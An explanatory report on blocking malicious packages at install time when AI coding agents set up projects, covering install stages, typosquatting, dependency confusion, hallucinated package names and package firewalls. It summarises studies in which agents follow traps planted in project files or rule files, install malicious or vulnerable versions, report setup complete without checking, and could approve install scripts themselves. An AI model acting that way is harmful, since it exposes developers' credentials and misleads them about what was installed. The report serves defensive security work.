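# Blocking known-malicious packages at install time when AI agents write the software

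## What happens when a coding agent installs a package?

Most software contains a great deal of code that its developers did not write. They download this code in packages, which are bundles of ready-made code for jobs such as parsing dates or connecting to a database. Each package has a name and a version number. Packages are stored on registries, public servers from which anyone can download and on which almost anyone can publish. The npm registry serves JavaScript and PyPI serves Python. npm alone holds more than 3.57 million packages and handles about 7 billion downloads a week, as Guo, Liu and colleagues report in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Developers usually download packages with a program called a package manager, such as npm (the same name as the registry) for JavaScript or pip for Python.

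Anyone can publish a package, including criminals. A malicious package typically steals passwords and access keys from the computer it runs on, and the thief uses them to get into cloud accounts or tamper with other packages. Until recently, a person chose which packages to install. Now a coding agent, a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands in a loop, installs packages as part of its work, often before anyone has reviewed the choice. One defence is to check each package when it is installed, using lists of known malware and facts such as the package's age, and to block any that fail. The order of events in an install determines where this check can run and what it can stop.

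### The model proposes, the harness runs

Developers often copy a project from the internet and ask an agent to set it up. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model reads the project's files and proposes commands. The harness, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, is the program that runs those commands and sets the model's permissions.

The model reads the setup instructions and the manifest, the file that lists the packages a project depends on, and then proposes a command such as `npm install` or `pip install`. Settings determine whether a person sees the command before it runs. Bagmar and Saraf tested four harnesses in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026). They describe Claude Code as showing each command for approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent ran commands immediately under the automatic-execution options used in the test.

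A harness can also run a hook, which is a program that starts at a fixed point, such as just before a command, and can refuse the command. A hook could look up a package before pip starts. None of the four harnesses came with such a hook; they relied on the model's reasoning or on the person watching.

Bagmar and Saraf call this missing check the install gap. In their account, the gap was tolerable when developers paused before pressing enter and might notice a misspelled name or a strange address, but agents remove that pause. That is plausible, though the pause cannot have caught everything. By Bagmar and Saraf's rough count, which includes copies of projects, more than 960 Python requirements files on GitHub contain a look-alike of the progress-bar package tqdm with two letters swapped, and people presumably wrote many of them.

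### The package manager turns a name into files

The install command includes a package name and sometimes a version. The package manager queries a registry for the available versions and, by default, takes the newest one that the manifest allows. Manifests often allow a range of versions, so the same command can fetch different code from one day to the next.

In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for calling language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users and their automated systems downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours they were available. PyPI's staff estimate that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs did not specify a version and so took the latest.

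A lockfile prevents this drift. It records the exact versions that the package manager chose, with a checksum for each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does), and later installs reproduce the list. PyPI's staff don't count a list of names and versions without checksums, such as the output of pip's `freeze` command, as a lockfile. But a lockfile protects only choices already made. When an agent adds or updates a package, the package manager chooses a version again, and if the newest release is malicious, it goes into the lockfile with a correct checksum.

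The package an agent requests is usually a small part of what it installs. That package has dependencies, which can have their own. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. In an older study cited by Bagmar and Saraf, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a user who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

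Attackers exploit that depth. The security firm ReversingLabs tracks one such campaign as PromptMink. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*, the attackers published legitimate-looking tools for cryptocurrency developers and hid the malware in secondary dependencies, which they repeatedly replaced. In February 2026, a commit that Anthropic's Claude Opus model reportedly co-wrote added one of the campaign's packages to an autonomous trading agent.

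Once the package manager has its list of packages, it downloads the files. At this stage, a package firewall, a tool between the package manager and the registry, refuses packages judged malicious. Normally, no code from the files has run yet. npm used to have an exception, because a dependency that came straight from a Git repository could get code to run during the download, even with scripts switched off. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives this as the reason npm 12 no longer fetches such dependencies without permission.

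### The package's code gets its first chance to run

An install script is code in a package that the package manager runs during installation. It has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. It also runs with the permissions of whoever started the install, so it can read whatever that person can read, including keys and saved logins. Guo and colleagues cite a figure that only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script. But if scripts were distributed randomly across packages, which is not quite the case, more than four in five dependency trees of 80 packages would contain at least one.

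For years npm automatically ran install scripts from every transitive dependency. GitHub, which owns npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12, which GitHub announced in July in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), skips dependencies' scripts until somebody approves them. According to npm's documentation, the approval goes into the manifest and by default covers only the reviewed version. Robert, a blogger who checked the registry's timestamps, found that the package manager pnpm had made the same change in January 2025.

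This closes a large security hole, but machines with an older npm still run scripts as before. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can also grant approval itself, since approval is a command with an option to approve everything at once.

pip's defaults are looser. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Python packages come in two formats. A wheel is a ready-built archive, which pip merely unpacks. A source distribution needs building on the user's machine, and the build runs the package's code. Users can tell pip to refuse source distributions. If they do not, a single transitive dependency that exists only as source is enough to bring code execution back, as the security company Veracode points out in *Python Package Installation Attacks*.

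Even a wheel can carry code that runs without being imported. Whenever Python starts, it processes certain startup files among the installed packages, and these can contain commands. Two of LiteLLM's March releases contained malware. In version 1.82.7, it was in the package's server component, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) notes that a program therefore had to import the package before the malware ran, whereas version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so installing it was enough.

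The malware's startup file took effect when Python next started, so PyPI's staff were slightly imprecise in writing that the malware "ran on install". The delay is short, though, because pip and many of the tools that an agent calls are Python programs.

Attackers used the method again in October 2026, in LiteLLM 1.107.0. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malware ran every time Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. It targeted cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser logins and coding agents' login files. A Python enhancement proposal would deprecate commands in these startup files for three years and then disallow them.

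The remaining moment is import, when a program loads the package to use it. Malware that runs at this point sits in the library's ordinary code and has the program's permissions, and npm 12 does nothing to stop it. In September 2026 researchers at the security company Checkmarx described indexed-btree, an imitation of a real npm package, which had no install script and started its malware from the library's normal functions. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports Checkmarx's view that attackers are adapting to npm 12. The timing is consistent with that view, since the package first appeared nine days after GitHub announced the change, but the technique is older. Nineteen look-alike npm packages, described in Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), used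 it in February, and LiteLLM 1.82.7 used it in March.

Import-time malware does nothing until a program imports the package, so a person who installs now and codes later may have some hours before the malware runs. Agents leave much less time. In Bagmar and Saraf's test, the setup task told the agent to install all dependencies and then import the main module to see whether it worked.

| Moment | Can the package's code run? | What can check here |
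|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the command | No | A person who must approve it, or a hook |
| The package manager resolves names and downloads files | Not normally | A package firewall; a lockfile, for versions chosen earlier |
| npm runs install scripts, or pip builds from source | Yes, unless settings forbid it | npm 12's approval list; pip's option to refuse source distributions |
| Python starts | Yes, if the package has a startup file | A scan of the files on disk, if it comes first |
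| A program imports the package | Yes | The same scan, or software that watches what running code does |

### Malicious packages and vulnerable ones

A malicious package is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. A vulnerable package contains a mistake that does no harm until an attacker finds a way to reach the flawed code in a working application. Many packages with known flaws run every day without incident.

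Security products do not always treat malicious and vulnerable packages separately. Replit, whose platform agents use to build and host applications, says its package firewall blocks malware and also some versions with known vulnerabilities, so a refused install does not by itself mean that the package was malicious. Attackers can also rely on vulnerable packages instead of writing malware. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the project's files request old versions with known flaws, which the agent then installs.

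### How a malicious package reaches a project

In the simplest attack, someone registers a package under a name one typo away from a popular one (`reqeusts` for `requests`) or a plausible variant of it (`azurecore` for `azure-core`), then waits for others to install it by mistake. Tschacher, whose work Bagmar and Saraf cite, counted 45,334 installs of packages with such names in two weeks across three package managers.

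Companies also keep their own packages on private registries. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a package manager that checks both may pick the stranger's. This is called dependency confusion, and the researcher Birsan used it to get into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. In the torchtriton case, a public package was installed in place of an internal dependency of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and stole SSH keys from people who ran the standard install.

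In a hijacked release, the developer chooses the right package, but an attacker has taken over a maintainer's account, or the automated pipeline that publishes new versions, and used it to release malware under the trusted name. Most malware on PyPI arrives as newly created packages, according to the registry's staff, but a hijacked release reaches the package's existing users. In October, according to LiteLLM (2026), the project's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version.

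Language models have also given attackers a new way to distribute malicious packages. Models sometimes recommend hallucinated packages, which do not exist in the registry. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to request it.

How a malicious package could be detected depends on the route it takes. A look-alike or hallucinated package has the wrong name, so a name check could catch it. When a private package is shadowed, the name is right but the source is wrong. A hijacked release has the right name and source, and only its content has changed, so a person or a tool has to examine that particular version.

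### Why a scan after installation comes too late

Many security tools check a project's packages only after the install, often when the developer publishes the application. That can be early enough for a vulnerability, because the flaw does nothing by itself and the developer still has time to upgrade. Malware may already have caused harm by then. Replit makes this argument in favor of its own product, but the October attack on LiteLLM supports it. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems. Moving to a clean version did not undo the theft, and a researcher at Aikido, another security firm, advised everyone who had installed the release to replace their credentials. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, victims should not start by checking with pip, because each start of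 Python ran the malware again.

A late scan may also find nothing. The indexed-btree malware ended by deleting its files and removing its trigger from the package's code. Where traces remain, a company can use a scan to identify which machines to rebuild. If the malware runs only on import, a scan before the first import can still catch it in time.

An install-time block checks a package as soon as the agent requests it. The check depends on a verdict, which is a machine's or a person's judgement of whether a package version is malicious. If the tool already has a verdict of "malicious", it keeps the files off the machine, so none of the package's install scripts, startup files or library code can run. The agent receives a refusal and can correct a misspelled name or hand the decision back to the developer. A version not yet judged malicious may pass.

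## How do coding agents choose packages, and how do the choices go wrong?

A coding agent gets package names from two main places. When it sets up an existing project, it takes them from the project's files, such as the README and the manifest. When it writes new code, the model supplies the names, usually from memory, without searching the registry. Both can be wrong. Project files may contain a misspelled name, a version with a known flaw or the address of a server that an attacker runs. A model may suggest a version that has since turned out to be unsafe, or a package that never existed.

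### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Agents now change dependencies in real projects often enough for researchers to count their mistakes. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618.

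Singla and colleagues looked up each added or updated version in a vulnerability database, counting only flaws disclosed before the pull request. Agents chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574) and people in 1.64% (659 of 40,110). In 87% of those 924 cases, a fixed version was already available.

The agents' choices were also harder to repair. For 36.8% of them, compared with 12.9% of people's, the nearest fix was in a new major version, which can break the code that uses the package. But 23.3% of the flaws people introduced were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

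Overall, agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, whereas people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This comparison probably makes agents look worse than they are. Singla and colleagues could not tell whether agents and people had worked on similar tasks, and their totals suggest they had not: people made nearly ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two. Some people were presumably upgrading many packages at once, which fixes many flaws. The gap between 2.46% and 1.64% depends less on such upgrades but could still reflect different projects or tasks.

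The study covers only vulnerable versions, so it does not show how an agent reacts to a package that an attacker wants it to install.

### Projects with a trap in them

Bagmar and Saraf tested this in June 2026 with twelve scenarios. Each was a working Python project with one trap in its ordinary setup files. The request to set up the project did not mention security.

The scenarios ran on nine combinations of harness and model: three Claude models in Claude Code, two of the same models in Copilot CLI, three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, and Cursor with automatic model selection. Most scenarios ran ten times per combination. Those that tested single misspelled names or vulnerable versions used ten different packages, with three runs each.

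Bagmar and Saraf counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided it or flagged it before installing anything. They mostly judged each run by what the agent had installed. But the misspelled names did not exist on PyPI during the test, so for those they counted an attempted install as a failure.

The table adds up the runs for all nine combinations. One scenario, the untrusted server, ran in two versions.

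| Trap in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a real name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Two files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| 377 misspelled names in one file | 44 of 90 |
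| Error message that suggests installing a package | 90 of 90 |
| Dependency confusion through a second server | 55 of 90 |
| Untrusted server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Server address hidden in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| Build file that redirects pip to another server | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

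Agents mostly caught wrong names. The main exception was plausible variants, where results varied widely between setups. Cursor installed the wrong name in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Across all scenarios with a single misspelled name, agents tried to install the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those runs the agent noticed the problem only afterwards, which would have been too late to block a malicious package.

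The models were also worse at spotting misspelled package names outside Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated part of the test on npm with `requets`, a misspelling of the package `request`. Opus 4.8 caught it every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment.

Agents did much worse with untrusted sources. A Python project can tell pip to look for packages on a second server as well as on PyPI. Companies do this routinely for their private packages, so the instruction looks normal even when the server belongs to an attacker. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that agents do worse here because models have read many security warnings about misspelled names and few about this setting, but they did not test this.

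Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was the only combination that caught every source trap in every run. When the server was on the same machine, it downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected keys and tokens, and refused to continue. In one failed run, Sonnet 4.6 never looked inside the package and reported that setup was complete.

Results were more divided on dependency confusion than on the other source traps. Every Claude model caught it in every run in both harnesses, while the Codex models and Cursor nearly always missed it.

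No agent refused a version with a known vulnerability. Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, but only after installing the package. The other combinations of model and tool produced no warning. The developer can still upgrade, but only if someone knows about the flaw.

The models had the knowledge to choose more safely. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused a particular vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. A different prompt, which told the Codex models to verify their sources, raised their detection of the hidden server from 0% to 93%, but they still installed the vulnerable version every time. An instruction seems to help only against the danger it names, so a developer would have to foresee each kind of attack.

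Agents did not reliably pass the package manager's warnings on to the developer either. In another test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable versions with npm, which prints a vulnerability report after an install. Opus passed the warning on all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. With pip, which prints no such report, neither model mentioned a vulnerability.

Most scenarios used a single example of an attack, so another server address or package might have produced different rates. The test used the models available in June 2026, and companies update models without changing their names, so later tests under the same model names might also give different results. Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, so the results do not show that agents are worse than developers at spotting these attacks. They also checked a few harmless projects, which the agents installed without false alarms.

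### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf also tested whether the outcome depended on the model alone. They gave Opus 4.8 the same project in two harnesses, with an untrusted server on the same machine. The model caught the trap in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI.

The result reversed when the untrusted server was on the internet and the model was Sonnet 4.6. Copilot CLI caught the trap in all 10 runs, and Claude Code caught it in none. Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Copilot CLI was not better for Sonnet in general, though, because the build file that redirected pip fooled Sonnet in every Copilot CLI run and in no Claude Code run.

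Bagmar and Saraf think Claude Code's approval step gave Opus a moment to act on its suspicions. They think Copilot CLI's standing instructions to the model, which emphasise security, made Sonnet wary of an unfamiliar internet address.

The first explanation is doubtful because nobody was there to approve commands during the runs. Swapping the harness also changes several things at once, including the standing instructions, so the test cannot isolate the cause. But it shows that a model's detection rate in one harness poorly predicts its rate in another, so a developer who changes tools but keeps the same model may lose protection without noticing. Bagmar and Saraf therefore recommend a fixed check before every install, whatever the model, and built a hook to try it.

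### Packages that do not exist

The traps above were in files the agent read, but hallucinated packages come from the model itself. In the largest early measurement, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run.

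Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models gave 199,840 answers in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and used the packages' creation dates to see which ones existed when the models named them.

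Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of hallucinated package mentions, at 3.63%, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.02%. Between 2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one hallucinated package. The best commercial model in the older study had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models have improved little. DeepSeek's open model, at 4.80%, now does about as well as the commercial ones, but smaller open models may not.

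Such rates depend on how researchers count. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because Python code often imports a package under a different name from its registry name, so correct code looked like a mistake. Modules that come with Python are not in the registry either, and counting them as hallucinations can raise the Python rate for small open models by up to 9.4 percentage points, according to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026). Churilov found no such modules among the names in question.

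An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. An attacker can't register all of these names, because four of the 16 on npm belong to a namespace that only its owner can publish in, and PyPI prohibits some names.

Only 25 of 2,282 hallucinated package names became real packages within about six months. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. Some of those may also be malicious, but researchers register such names too, to keep attackers away. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

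Djire and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce hallucinations without retraining, using eight small open models and four programming languages. Five changed how the model selects each piece of text, one had the model review its own answer, and one gave it a list of relevant packages from the registry before it answered. Without any of these defences, 29.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist.

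The registry list worked best, but it only cut the average to 18.1%. It helped with Python, Ruby and Rust but made seven of the eight models worse on JavaScript. Djire and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to install a nonexistent package. With these prompts, the rate for Mistral 7B, the best model under normal conditions, rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. Giving the model the registry list or asking it to review its answer usually helped most, because the other methods don't check whether a package exists.

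*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a better result for a locally run coding model, which repeated only one of ten invented names it was asked to use. Ten prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, and the small models in both studies are weaker than those used by most commercial agents.

The studies by Churilov and by Djire and colleagues tested models that answered questions, whereas an agent can search the registry or notice that an install has failed. There is less evidence on how often agents request hallucinated packages. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project used the package Celery without naming it in its documentation, and all seven models found the right name in every run, though this was an easy case because Celery is well known.

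No npm package called react-codeshift existed until January 2026, when Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. The package was empty, but it began to receive downloads, some of them apparently from agents following those instructions.

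Aikido traces the name to two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which a model had apparently blended. It first appeared in a single commit (a saved change to a project's code) that added 47 model-written skills (files of instructions for agents). People then copied and translated the files without checking the name. The 237 repositories include these copies, so they do not represent 237 independent mistakes. One hallucination can persist long after the model's answer, because every agent that reads the file gets the same wrong name.

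Attackers can plant such instructions to steer agents towards their own packages, as Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust Me, Import This*. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) also finds this.

### A malicious package in a commit by an agent

In the PromptMink campaign, a commit that named Claude Opus as co-author added malware to a project. Pezo's *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, ReversingLabs' own report, dates the commit to 28 February 2026. The malicious package, `@validate-sdk/v2`, was presented as a data validation tool but stole secrets from the machine and gave the attackers access to users' wallets. ReversingLabs links the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group.

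According to VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent*, the commit added `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, a toolkit that depended on the malware, `@validate-sdk/v2`. A developer who reviewed only the line the agent added would have seen the toolkit's name but not the malware's.

Pezo writes that the agent added the package, but the co-author line proves only that the model took part in the commit. The developer may have asked for the toolkit by name. In that case the agent installed what it was told to without checking, as in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. If the model chose the toolkit itself, the attackers had made a package that a model would recommend, which is more worrying because it could happen in many projects.

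The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers first uploaded the malware to npm in October 2025, about four months before the commit. The campaign used more than 300 package versions, according to SC Media.

### What a list of known malware could stop

A malware list could have stopped PromptMink if somebody had identified `@validate-sdk/v2` as malicious before 28 February and the tool had checked transitive dependencies as well as the package the agent requested. Researchers had four months to find it. But attackers who publish hundreds of versions can replace a package once it is on a list, so blocking one version does not necessarily block the next.

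A malware list can also stop a look-alike package when the agent doesn't notice the misspelled name, but only if researchers have already reported the package. One published an hour ago would not be on the list yet. The misspelled names in Bagmar and Saraf's tests did not exist on PyPI, so no malware list would have contained them.

If a hallucinated package does not exist, the install fails and no list is needed. The danger starts when somebody registers the name, because a check that the package exists then passes. A malware list helps only after someone has examined the new package. The 23 names with a history of malware are a partial exception, because databases already hold records of them. But the registries have removed that malware, so a list would mainly protect companies that still keep their own copies of old packages.

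Malware lists are less able to cover untrusted sources, because they usually record names and versions on public registries, while an attacker's server can offer any name and version. In Bagmar and Saraf's dependency-confusion test, the server offered version 99.0.0 of pytest, a popular testing tool, which is far above any real release. A list of malicious PyPI releases wouldn't normally include that version, because it wasn't released there. It is more useful to check whether the project should be downloading from that server at all.

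A malware list doesn't cover vulnerable versions, which require a separate database of known flaws. The 924 vulnerable choices that Singla and colleagues found, and all 270 that Bagmar and Saraf's agents installed, involved legitimate packages, so a tool that checks only for malware would let them through.

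## How does a package firewall stop an install?

A malware list is useful only if a program checks it after the agent requests a package and before the files arrive, which is what a package firewall does. *What Is a Dependency Firewall?* (Thomson, 2026) compares it to a network firewall that inspects packages instead of network traffic. Thomson works for Aikido, which sells a package firewall. Most descriptions of these tools come from their makers and explain how the tools are supposed to behave, but they are not independent tests.

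Package firewalls have three main designs. A wrapper works out what a command would install and checks the whole list before the command runs. A local proxy lets the command start and checks each download. A company-wide mirror replaces the public registry and offers only versions that pass its rules.

### Checking the whole list first

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, released a free wrapper called Supply-Chain Firewall in December 2024. The developer or agent puts `scfw run` in front of an ordinary command, as in `scfw run npm install react`. Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall*, the tool's README, describes what version 3.1.0 from June 2026 then does:

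1. It collects every package version that the command would install, including transitive dependencies.
2. It checks each version against four sources: Datadog's public dataset of malicious packages, the public advisory database OSV.dev, the registry's record of when the version came out, and any list the user has added.
3. If any source reports a critical problem with any package, which usually means malware, the wrapper refuses to run the command.
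4. If there are only warnings, it shows them and asks the user whether to go ahead.
5. If there are no findings, it runs the original command.

The wrapper needs only names and version numbers for its lookups, because it does not examine the packages' code. It also checks packages that the package manager has already downloaded and cached. In a demonstration in Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Supply-Chain Firewall* (2024), the wrapper checked all nine packages before pip took them from its cache.

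The drawback is that the wrapper checks only the commands it recognizes. Version 3.1.0 inspects `install` for npm and pip, and four commands for Poetry, another Python package manager. It lets every other subcommand run unchecked, including `npm ci`, which installs exactly what a lockfile records and is common on build servers. If a malicious version got into a lockfile before anyone had reported it, `npm ci` would keep installing it even after it appeared on the malware lists.

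If the package manager is too old for the wrapper to inspect, the wrapper refuses the install by default. Users can apparently override this, because Datadog has a rule, *Supply Chain Firewall unverified package manager command*, for finding such unchecked commands in the logs. The README doesn't specify whether the wrapper also refuses installs when it can't reach a data source, so a team should test that case before relying on the tool.

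### A refusal from start to finish

Datadog Security Labs demonstrates the wrapper with `passports-js`, a package whose name is easy to confuse with `passport`, a popular JavaScript login library. When the user types `scfw run npm install passports-js`, the wrapper finds that npm would install version `0.0.1-security` and looks up that version.

Datadog's own dataset lists the package as malicious, and OSV has an advisory for that version, MAL-2024-8868. Either finding would be enough to block the install. The wrapper prints both with a link to the advisory, followed by the message "The installation request was blocked. No changes have been made." The block happens before npm downloads or runs anything.

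The version in Datadog's example, `0.0.1-security`, is the one npm uses for the harmless placeholders it publishes after removing malware. By the time Datadog recorded the example, the install would have done no damage even without the wrapper. The example shows that the lookup works, but not that it would have blocked the malware while it was still available.

### A question that nobody is there to answer

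The same article shows an install of version 2.2.1 of urllib3, a Python library for web requests. OSV has an advisory for this version too, but it describes a vulnerability, so the wrapper displays the prompt "Proceed with installation?" and the user declines. The README shows the same prompt for a newer urllib3 version with a flaw rated "High".

A firewall can reasonably ask a person whether to install a package with a vulnerability, because that person may know that the application never uses the flawed part. There is seldom a similar reason to install malware.

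An agent running unattended has nobody to pass the question to, so the command might wait indefinitely, or the model might answer the question itself. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's main test never refused a vulnerable version, so they would probably often have answered yes, though a question that names the flaw might lead to better decisions.

Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall GitHub Action* sets up the wrapper on GitHub's build servers and changes the default so that warnings block the install when nobody can answer them. Administrators can choose to allow such installs instead. The Action also sets a minimum age of 24 hours for new releases.

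Blocking is the safer choice for an agent, and it is often practical. Singla and colleagues found that a fixed version usually exists already, so the agent can install that instead. Switching versions is harder when the flaw is in a transitive dependency, because the agent may have to wait for another package's maintainer to update.

### Checking each download

Socket, a security company, uses the second design in Socket Firewall. The free version also goes in front of a command, as in `sfw npm install`. It starts a temporary proxy, a program that relays network traffic, and sends the package manager's requests through it (Bustad, 2025, *Introducing Socket Firewall*), rather than trying to predict what the command will do.

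For each download, the proxy reads the package's name, version and registry from the request and sends them to Socket's online service. If the service allows the package, the proxy fetches the file. Otherwise, the package manager gets an error. In Bustad's example, the proxy blocks `lodahs`, a misspelling of the popular package lodash.

The proxy covers transitive dependencies because the package manager has to download them too. It also checks `npm ci` the same way as `npm install`, because it doesn't depend on a list of subcommands.

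Package managers normally use encrypted connections, which a proxy cannot read. Semgrep, another security company, says the installer for its local proxy solves this by adding a certificate to the ones that the machine trusts. The package manager can then connect to the proxy as if it were the registry, and the proxy makes its own connection to the real registry. However, an attacker who stole the certificate's key might be able to impersonate other websites to that machine.

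Caches are the main weakness of this design. If the package manager already has a file, it makes no request, so the proxy can't block it. Socket therefore advises users to clear their caches when they start using the firewall. Semgrep's firewall has the same weakness with Gradle, a build tool for Java. Clearing the cache once isn't a lasting fix, because a version that passed the check on Monday and was found to be malicious on Tuesday can still install from the cache on Wednesday.

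The free version of Socket's firewall does not work offline. It allows any version of a package that Socket has not scanned yet, and it blocks only malware that a person has confirmed. If Socket's AI suspects a package but nobody has reviewed it, the firewall prints a warning and lets the download continue. Customers of the paid version can choose to block both unscanned and suspected packages.

A warning is of little use to an agent because the model usually reads the output after the command has finished, and by then an install script may have run. Socket says its AI caught malware in tinycolor, a widely used npm package, within an hour of its release. Under the free version's rules, an agent that requested such a release would still get it until a person confirmed the verdict.

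Local proxies also differ in what data they send to the seller. Semgrep's proxy sends each package's name and version to Semgrep and requires the user to sign in. Socket's free version collects the names and versions of installed packages and sometimes the name of the user's GitHub organisation, and users cannot turn this off. Aikido's free tool, Safe Chain, downloads the malware list to the user's machine, and Aikido says it shares no build data.

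### A registry that offers only approved versions

In the third design, the company gives every developer's machine and build server a new registry address, so npm and pip send their requests to a server the company controls. That server fetches packages from the public registry and checks them before passing them on. Socket's *Configuration Reference* describes one such server, Socket Registry Firewall. This design also checks transitive dependencies, for the same reason a local proxy does, as long as every request goes to the new address.

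A mirror can refuse to serve a file. It can also leave unapproved versions off the list it sends to the package manager, which then picks an older version without reporting an error.

Endor Labs, another security company, put its own firewall on its developers' machines. *Customer Zero* (Powley, 2026) reports that the firewall stopped about 135 installs a day at first, roughly one per developer. Nearly all were ordinary releases less than 24 hours old, which the company's cooldown blocked. In more than 99% of cases where the newest version was installed, the package manager had chosen it without anyone asking for it. Once the firewall began removing new versions from the list of available versions, blocked installs almost disappeared for Python and JavaScript.

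This should suit agents too, because an agent that gets an older, approved version has no error to fix or work around. It helps less when a manifest or lockfile requires the exact version the mirror has removed.

Powley's evidence that the firewall stopped an attack is weaker. The article describes several "near misses", in which someone installed a harmless version of a package within hours of an attack on it. But the registry had already removed the malicious version before each install, so the firewall did not block any malware in those cases.

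A mirror can also apply rules that don't depend on identifying malware. Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, lets a company mark a public registry as untrusted. If the company already has its own `acme-utils` 1.2.0, Cloudsmith ignores a stranger's `acme-utils` 9.9.0 on npm. This prevents one kind of dependency confusion even if nobody has examined the stranger's package.

Socket Registry Firewall is a mirror that, by default, allows a package and records a warning if Socket's service does not respond or has not scanned that version. Administrators can change each setting separately, for example to allow installs during an outage but refuse unscanned versions. The defaults keep developers working, but they also mean that an outage at Socket removes the protection for everyone who uses the mirror. If the mirror itself is down, machines configured to download only through it cannot get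 new packages.

Like a local proxy, a mirror cannot block a file that is already in the developer's cache. The firewall's position also matters when a company has a private registry that keeps copies of public packages. Endor Labs' *Package Firewall policy* places the firewall between the private registry and the public ones, so requests that the private registry can answer from its own copies presumably never reach the firewall. Socket's server can also stand in front of the private registry, where it checks every request it receives.

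### Three products compared

Aikido Safe Chain and Semgrep's Malware Firewall, which is in private beta, are local proxies, while Replit puts its firewall in the network of the platform where its agents work.

| | Aikido Safe Chain | Semgrep Malware Firewall | Replit Package Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Proxy on the developer's machine or build server | Proxy on each employee's machine | Replit's network |
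| Data source | Aikido's malware list | Semgrep's own database, which takes in OSV data every two hours | Socket |
| Coverage | npm, npx, yarn, pnpm, pnpx, bun, bunx, pip, uv, uvx, Poetry and pipx | Packages from npm, PyPI, Maven, Cargo and Go registries | npm, yarn, pnpm, pip and Go modules |
| Default behaviour | Blocks malware and withholds releases less than 48 hours old | Blocks malware once an administrator turns it on; has no cooldown | Always on; blocks malware and some vulnerable versions |

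Datadog's wrapper prompts the user about whether to install a vulnerable version. In an example from Replit, its agent is blocked from installing form-data, a real npm package, because of a known vulnerability. The agent gets the explanation in its chat, so it can choose another version without waiting for a person.

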